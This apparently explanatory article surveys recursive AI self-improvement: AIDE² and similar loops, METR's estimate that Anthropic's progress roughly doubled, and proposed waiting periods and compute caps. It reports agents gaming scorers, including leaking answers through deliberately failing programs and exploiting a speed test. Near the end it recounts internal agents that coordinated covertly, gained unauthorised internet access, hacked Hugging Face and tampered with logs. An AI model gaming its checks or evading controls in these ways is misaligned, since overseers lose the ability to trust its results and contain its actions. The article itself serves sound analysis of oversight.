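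They were also smaller than the best human contribution of the previous weeks. The record table for *nanochat*, the training program the agent was working on, shows that switching datasets had just cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%. An agent that can't change the data can't find such an improvement. Improvements may also become rarer as a program gets better. An earlier run shown by Garry's List kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%, while the two-day run kept 3%. The two runs may have started from different code, however.

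Autoresearch does not improve the agent that runs the experiments. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) states that "the agent ends the run as it started." The small model that the agent trains is also far too weak to replace it.

Similar systems have had mixed results against people. NanoGPT-Bench is a test based on months of human work on training a small model. Agents including autoresearch mostly adjusted settings and recovered only 9.3% of the human progress, according to a summary on backlist. But in announcing a computing deal with the company Recursive, Amazon says Recursive's automated research system beat a record that had taken people two years to set.

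### AIDE²

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, comes closer to recursive self-improvement because its agents work on an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. An inner agent spends a fixed budget improving code for research tasks, such as training a model to a target. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the new version if it does better on hidden data. The inner agent sees only a separate public score, which makes cheating harder. The outer agent uses Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one uses Gemini 3 Flash, and both models stay fixed.

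In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the inner agent's average score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final inner agent kept several approaches going instead of always building on its best solution so far, as the original had. It also summarised its history, making prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter and leaving more of the budget for experiments.

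The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. A loop would keep about 4.2 of 99 useless rewrites by chance alone, according to the calculation above. Two further runs kept two and four, bringing the average over the three runs to 4.3.

Tests on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, including a weather forecasting benchmark unlike any task in the run. But the version from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of them, so the last two accepted rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

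During this run, Weco's human-built agent was always the outer agent. The inner agent became a better researcher but never took over the outer agent's job of rewriting agents. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, giving the outer role to the agent from step 47 in three runs and to Weco's human-built agent in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent and lasted 50 steps.

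The average final scores were 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with Weco's. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much. The test could also have missed a large improvement over the simple agent from which the discovered agent evolved, because it compared the discovered agent with a strong human design.

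### Testing for a better improver

It is hard to tell from an ordinary run whether the improver has got better. If an early version adds ten points to a weak agent's score and a later version adds four to a strong agent's, the later version might be a worse improver, or it might be a better one working on an agent that is harder to improve. A fair test gives both versions copies of the same agent and the same budget, as the ignition test did.

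Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver and 23 report some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison doesn't meet this standard, because the two runs went on to work on different agents. A test of Hyperagents, a system in which even the procedure for making changes can be edited, doesn't meet it either. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that this test moved the improver to new tasks together with the agent it had improved.

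In three of the four studies that ran the fair test, the later improver did better. In one of these, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In the fourth study, of a system called STOP, the later improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. These results are real but limited evidence that an AI system can make itself a better improver. For the loop to accelerate, the advantage would have to keep growing as researchers repeated the test with later versions, and neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor the AIDE² experiment tested that.

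### Why the gains run out

All four systems leave the underlying model unchanged during a run. Ord expects this limit to stop agents that only rewrite their scaffolds. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into their best agent, its SWE-bench score rose from 50% to 59.5% without further rewriting. The same model scored only 19% in the original agent, so the scaffold mattered too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could rewrite its own training program and update the model, but each round would take far more computing power and time.

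A fixed scorer also limits improvement. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the scorer can distinguish. If two agents pass every test, for example, the loop has no basis for choosing the better one. The paper's method changes the scorer as the agents improve.

An evaluator that develops alongside the agents can come to share their faults. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that when the Cambridge system's own grader was left off the judging panel, the mathematical proof writer that the system had evolved roughly matched a human-designed one but did not beat it, scoring 4.03 against 4.08.

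Gains can also shrink within a few rounds. In ECG-RSI, one of the systems in the audit, the error rate on the data guiding the changes fell from 40% to 21% over three rounds. The gains on outside tests were 13.07 points, then 3.01, then 0.38, and results on three of the seven tests got worse in the last round.

### How agents exploit the score

An agent can raise its score without getting better at the intended task, sometimes by fitting the test too closely. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-rewriting coding agent, improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks used to develop it, but gained only 10 and 13.3 points on two sets of unseen tasks.

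Agents can also exploit mistakes in the scorer. The audit describes a robot-control loop that accepted changes only after they passed several tests, yet never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test checked whether the robot had come within a certain distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also had to repair the system about twice for every skill it accepted.

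Bhavsar describes a more deliberate case in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An agent that couldn't solve a task wrote a program designed to fail so that the error messages would reveal the answers, which it then submitted. Bhavsar says stronger models do this kind of thing more often and more subtly.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement works best where the check on a model's work is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. When a model trained on its own judgements in one experiment, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so adding more AI judges may not solve the problem.

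AIDE² offers some evidence that self-improvement doesn't have to increase cheating. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to write faster GPU kernels, then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether they were still faster. The original agent exploited the speed test in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, although no step of the run had rewarded honesty. Weco's own agent exploited it in 39%, only about three more cases than the final agent.

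The final agent also fixed a bug in one task's scoring program, which had marked every test as failed whenever one crashed. The fix was useful, but an agent with enough access to fix its own scorer could also use that access to cheat.

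## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

An agent that improves a small program doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company's research, which also depends on staff, chips and the difficulty of the remaining problems. In 2026, METR tried to measure the overall speed-up at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI now caused most of the acceleration. The pace of progress can double even when the loop behind it is too weak to sustain itself, but some researchers have used this finding to argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could arrive within a year.

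### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR worked from records and didn't try these models itself.

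Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Anthropic gave a similar estimate in its public risk report in August, acknowledging a significant speed-up from AI but putting it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the confidential version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate only slightly under two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

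Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure which was right. METR kept control of its conclusions, so the report is still an independent judgement.

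### One steeper line

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks. Under other assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

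When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the combined figure less reliable.

A single unusually good model can also look like faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may still have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found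 that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fit the points quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump happens only once, while a faster pace adds extra progress every month.

Measurement is also getting harder. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of its benchmarks that there is little room for scores to rise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models.

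### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can accelerate without AI systems doing any of the research, because a good new method can speed it up for a while even if people invented it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. The acceleration appears to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

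METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Its evidence for this estimate is mostly secret, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. According to Brinsa, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more.

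This describes AI helping people more than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined METR's two main figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that AI alone speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Attributing 80% of one doubling to AI gives a similar figure, 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

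### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the secret evidence.

AI improves through better software and more training compute. METR's report indicates that growth in compute has not sped up, so all the extra progress must come from software. If software and compute each used to supply half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If software supplied two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

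The next step is from software to the people who improve it. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't speed up software progress proportionally. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives

pace of software progress = √(labour × compute for experiments).

Compute for experiments is still growing as before, so any increase in the pace of progress has to come from extra labour. Doubling the pace requires 4 times as much labour (2²), and tripling it requires 9 times as much (3²).

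Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need more help from AI just to maintain it, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. This means it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which would achieve more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched this speedup by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

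The square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 with equal weights, and nobody has established that these values hold for AI research. The table uses the formula from the earlier discussion of compute to show how much labour other elasticities would require.

| Elasticity | Labour needed for software to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
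| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

If labour's weight is only a third, as OpenAI's research costs suggest, the factors must be cubed instead of squared, which gives 8 to 27.

The result is even more sensitive to METR's main estimate. The same steps imply that labour has risen two- to threefold if Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 16- to 25-fold if it is 3 times. A tenfold rise is therefore a reasonable central guess, but the range is very wide.

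The harder it is for labour to replace compute, the more AI must have sped up researchers' work to have doubled the pace of AI progress. But the same difficulty means that speeding up researchers further will achieve less. A large speed-up of researchers is therefore weaker evidence for future acceleration than it may seem.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

Cotra notes that a factor of ten is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

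People often overestimate productivity gains from AI. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do work on their own open-source projects with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. In a later METR survey (2026), technical workers recalled that AI had made their work in March 2025 about 1.3 times as valuable. This is much more favourable than the trial result, though the comparison is rough because the two groups did different work.

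Tools have improved much since that trial. A February progress report by METR (2026) refers to new data on how AI accelerates software developers. Survey respondents estimated that their work in March 2026 was worth twice what it would have been without AI, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times a year later. They also reported working three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because people use some of the time they save on less important tasks.

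Anthropic's surveys have further weaknesses. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. In April, Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were true of all their work, the company would be equally happy to lose its AI systems if its staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

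There is also evidence that the true gain is large. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies that researchers' total output has more than doubled, though coding is only part of their job. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in research output, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR researchers disagree with the conclusion, and Anthropic says that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

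The employees' 12-fold estimate therefore adds little support to Cotra's tenfold estimate. Both may be roughly right, but the estimates could also agree if people misjudged their own speed by a factor of two or three.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra then calculates what would happen if the speed-up continued. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on research to doubling the pace of research. At the doubled pace, the same amount of progress would take six months, and the pace would double again. The next doubling would take three months and the one after that six weeks. The series 6 + 3 + 1½ + … adds up to 12 months, at which point AI's ability would be infinite. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes this calculation in a call to halt AI development almost immediately.

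Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and expects software to reach a limit before then, though one far beyond today's AI. The extrapolation's weakest assumption is that every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling took 50% more progress than the last, the doublings would last nine months, then just under seven, then five, and so on, adding up to three years. If each took twice as much progress as the last, the pace would double once a year and never become infinite.

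It is also uncertain when the speedup started. Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR's index rose by almost as much as it would have in two years at the old pace. If AI needed all of that progress to double the pace, the next doubling would take a year, and that doubling and all later ones would take two years in total. But the speedup may have started later. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, which fits Cotra's shorter estimate.

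The public data don't show a series of doublings. METR's main analysis describes the whole year after October 2025 with one steeper line, which means progress was faster but its pace didn't keep rising. METR thinks AI replaced other causes of the acceleration during that year. That is consistent with a strengthening loop, but the evidence for METR's view is secret.

Other forecasters have reached similar conclusions. All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, as giving superintelligence about a one in three chance within a year. These forecasts do not independently confirm Cotra's, since they all draw heavily on METR's report and Shlegeris refers readers to Cotra's calculation.

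Even with its most aggressive settings, the AI Futures Project's own model had also implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues could not work out why it was wrong. Such a large error is a reason to take fast progress more seriously, but also to doubt the model's new dates.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI researchers of that quality will probably exist by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace, with no self-reinforcing loop to accelerate it.

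### A doubled pace without a self-sustaining loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used published data to estimate whether AI was already contributing enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Their test is whether the product described earlier exceeds 1. This product is the returns to research effort (r), multiplied by how much AI ability responds to better software and by how much research effort responds to more capable AI.

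They take r to be about 1 and estimate from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the product to exceed 1.

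The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, the gain was about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

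With the 9% figure, the product is about 0.56, so each gain in software leads to a further gain a little over half as large. A loop of that strength can still double the pace of progress. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would improve software by one step a year, and each step leads to another half step through better AI. Once the effects have built up, software improves by 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 steps a year. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would slow and eventually almost stop.

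Progress at twice the old pace could equally be the first stage of a loop whose product is above 1. As long as its staff and compute are growing, Anthropic can't tell from its pace alone which case it is in.

The estimate of 0.56 is rough. It is probably too high in one respect, because the reported fourfold gain is doubtful and labour is only one input to research. But the estimate also depends on r. At the higher value of 2.1 mentioned earlier, the threshold would be only about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it.

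Cunningham and colleagues also think that each index point has recently been worth more than before. For instance, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The October polls at Anthropic allow a crude check. The reported speed-up tripled from 4 to 12 in six months, while the company's index was rising by about 29 points a year. That is an increase of about 8% per point, close to the earlier figure and well below 15%. The comparison mixes two surveys and two versions of the index, so it can't rule out that the loop is getting stronger.

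In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with fixed compute. More capable AI has added much more research labour than he expected. Progress has also roughly doubled in pace without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest limits that some economists have proposed. In the table above, for example, no amount of labour could make software improve three times as fast if the elasticity were 0.5. Progress could still be limited to five or ten times the old pace.

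*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a low limit on acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the details behind the finding.

### Better benchmark scores and broader usefulness

METR's figure of two applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on other work may be slower. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. A program can often check narrow capabilities more easily than broad ones.

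Narrow and broad ability could therefore improve at very different rates, even in the same models at the same company. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% less time than the last and always adds the same amount to narrow ability. Progress on research benchmarks then accelerates. But if each doubling adds only half as much to broad ability as the one before, broad progress slows by a third with each doubling, because ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔.

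AI-written code can pass a benchmark's tests without doing everything a software project's maintainers need. METR asked maintainers to judge AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

Narrow progress could still speed up the loop, for the reasons given earlier about biology and other slow fields. But that progress might stall if the next major gains require abilities that automatic tests don't reward, such as a sense of which problems matter. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could spread. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which could then help AI learn many kinds of work.

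### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries in other fields should also become more frequent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a study from August, collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in their rate:

| Kind of discovery | Change in pace by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | Sharp acceleration |
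| Mathematical results | Some acceleration, though harder to measure objectively |
| Optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms | No dramatic acceleration |

AI is well suited to finding security flaws because an agent can search large amounts of code and often test whether an attack works. A simple count of these flaws gives minor and serious ones the same weight unless researchers adjust for severity. Mathematical results are even harder to count meaningfully, since one theorem may matter more than a thousand others.

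The result for optimisations is the most relevant to AI research, which depends on finding more efficient algorithms. It is some evidence against a general speed-up as large as Anthropic's employees report. But public optimisation problems may already be close to their limits, and outside researchers have much less compute than a leading AI company. METR also points out that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't disclose. They have especially strong reason to keep more efficient training methods secret, so public records might not show a speed-up in the work that matters most to the loop.

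## Whether people could slow or stop the loop

People could still slow or stop a loop that no longer needed them if they noticed it in time, had a way to slow the work and were willing to use it. Anthropic faced a small-scale test of this in 2026. The company came close to a warning threshold it had set for itself, and people disagreed about whether it had crossed that threshold. It then adopted a much weaker speed limit than its chief executive recommended.

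### What measurements can reveal

Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. Later returns can make up for weak early ones or offset strong early ones. In the earlier example, each turn took 10% less time than the last, but one loop could keep shortening its turns forever while the other could not go below a week. After two years, the loops had identical records, with a 33,000-fold improvement in each, although the first was six months from infinity.

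Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Even if this pattern continued forever, the measure would never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against it. He also suggests watching how the returns change and how short each turn of the loop can become.

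Progress can become dangerously fast without accelerating toward infinity. Speed is easier to measure than that kind of acceleration, but measuring it takes time. METR had a year of Anthropic's internal scores and still thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the next doubling of the pace took six months, as in Cotra's extrapolation, a measurement that also needed a year of data would confirm the doubling only after it had happened.

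Ord therefore suggests requiring leading developers to report how long each turn of the loop takes, especially for pre-training and for post-training on problems that a program can check. Developers can measure these times with a calendar, whereas measuring ability requires benchmarks where scores can still rise. Chan and colleagues would also have them report the share of research contributions that AI makes, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and incidents involving internal systems. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of r. They say existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

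### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic set its threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. A loop too weak to sustain itself can double the pace of progress, so crossing this threshold would not show that the loop had become self-sustaining.

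Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two, but the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the confidential version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

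In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold speedup from a doubling. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a company can argue that the pace has doubled or that it hasn't, and the company holds most of the evidence. A rule could avoid this by taking effect as soon as a company can no longer rule out a doubling. By that standard, Anthropic had crossed the threshold by August, because its confidential report called a doubling plausible.

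Outsiders had much less warning. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The change was not clear from public models' scores alone.

Outside inspectors could help because they could study evidence that a company withholds from the public to avoid helping its rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent testing before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

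### How much a waiting period would slow progress

The same essay proposes a waiting period to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei says it may increase this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

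The waiting period delays the feedback without changing its strength, so it works more like delayed neutrons in a reactor. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", but a control rod lowers k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

The effect of making new systems wait before they do research depends on how fast the loop already is. Suppose AI ability grows at a rate proportional to the ability of the systems doing the research, and doubles every 30 days. With a 60-day wait, ability would double every 60 days instead, because the systems doing the research would always be one doubling behind the newest ones and would produce improvements half as fast as the newest ones could. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases.

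| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99 days | 125 days | 140 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days | 37 days |

A fixed delay in each turn of the loop slows a fast loop much more than a slow one, which it barely affects. Like a minimum turn length, it also rules out singular growth, meaning growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

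More detailed models suggest modest delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

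In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If it covered only large jumps in ability, a company could keep improving its current model in small steps, which could sustain the loop without the wait. Both estimates are rough because they come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, which had badly underestimated the speed-up in 2026.

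Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the calculation slightly underestimates the effect. But a pause can have other benefits. Amodei says this one let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

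Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly small. If superintelligence were six model generations away, as he assumes, the waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop.

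### Stronger brakes

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Companies could also have to show that they can monitor their automated research before continuing it. A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce because the measurements are too rough, which also makes Anthropic's threshold hard to apply.

People could stop work in a data centre without measuring how intelligent an AI system is. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures for pausing specific research workloads. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary customer use, which may run on the same kind of chips.

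Lifland's group favours a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap would control the loop's speed more directly than a waiting period would, because AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. However, a fixed cap would weaken as software improved, since the same chips could do more research. Regulators would have to keep tightening it to hold the pace steady.

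Fermi also had the advantage that uranium could not interfere with his control rods, whereas AI agents have already evaded controls. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection.

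This incident shows that any method for slowing or stopping AI systems needs testing on those systems, though it doesn't show that AI systems would resist being switched off. People may become worse at such testing as they do less of the research themselves and lose the expertise to spot problems. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. Fermi's group had likewise rehearsed its emergency procedures before raising k above 1.

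### Competition between companies and countries

Fermi's group was in a race too, since many of its scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But putting the rod back in barely delayed them, whereas slowing AI research for months could make a company lose its lead. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a company that adopted a 60-day wait when its rivals didn't would reach superintelligence about four months later than it otherwise would, so it could stay ahead only if its lead were longer than that.

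The Straits Times links Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait to investor pressure to keep releasing models and keep up with competitors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubted that Anthropic's call for one was genuine. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait, so he was too pessimistic about whether a company would act at all. But both steps are small, and neither shows that a company would accept a large loss.

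Amodei hopes that companies will copy one another's safety practices. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails, which suggests some agreement between rivals. But Amodei admits that a company has the most influence over others when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that this strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

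In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Each company would give up less under a shared limit than by slowing down alone, provided that everyone could check that the others were complying. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend developing ways to verify such agreements.

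Competition between countries divides even people who want to slow down. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He favours talks with China and controls on exports to it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

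### Objections to slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones can. It applies less well to a waiting period, which would mostly burden the companies with the most capable models. In his November essay, Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and says that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter safety laws. A company trying to shape regulation for its own benefit would normally want weaker liability and less freedom for states to pass such laws.

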